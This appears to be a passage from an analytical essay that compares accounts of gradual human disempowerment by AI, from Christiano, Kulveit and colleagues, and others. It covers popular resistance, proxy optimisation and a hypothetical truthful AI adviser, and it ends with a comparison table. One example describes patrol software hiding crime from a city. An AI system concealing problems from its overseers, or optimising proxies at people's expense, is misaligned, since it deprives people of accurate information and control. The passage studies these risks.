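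Jedlička expects organised resistance to AI, like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, and he expects outcomes to differ between the United States, Europe and China.

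Jedlička argues that people can resist without understanding their situation. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for them. This weakens any story in which people go along passively, including Christiano's default picture. But a movement that misidentifies the cause may demand the wrong remedy, which is what Christiano expects of populist reform. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain a revolt.

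*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the disempowerment scenario as a chain of events in which AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. In this version of gradual failure, the harm would be obvious even without a better measure of welfare. The paper's remedies are to manage how AI enters society and to make sure that people's needs are met.

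### What a truthful adviser would change

These accounts differ in how much it would help if everyone had an AI adviser that always told the truth in terms they could follow. Early in Christiano's story, the adviser would tell a city that its patrol software was hiding crime, and the city could replace the software. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, it would tell a company's owner that replacing the staff will weaken people's influence, but that competitors will replace theirs anyway. Knowing this wouldn't be enough, because the owner would also need an agreement with the competitors, which the adviser might help to negotiate.

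| Account | What is optimised | What people fail to understand | Would better understanding alone avert the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay | Measurable proxies | How to repair the proxies, and later whether things are going well | Quite possibly, if it came before people lost the power to act |
| Christiano's 2023 talk | Results that people rate highly | How AI systems work in the most important fields | It would reduce the risk, but some would remain |
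| Kulveit and colleagues | Profit, state power and the spread of ideas, with ever less need for people | Markets, laws and bureaucracies, mainly as a consequence | No, because people would also have to overcome competition |
| The strongest version in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | Status, profit and users' approval | Little that they couldn't find out, though many deny it | Only if people accepted what they were told |
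| *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* | Economic efficiency | The long-term value of autonomy | It would help, but autonomy would still cost money |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Output from AI labour | Nothing essential to the story | No, because people would still need an income |
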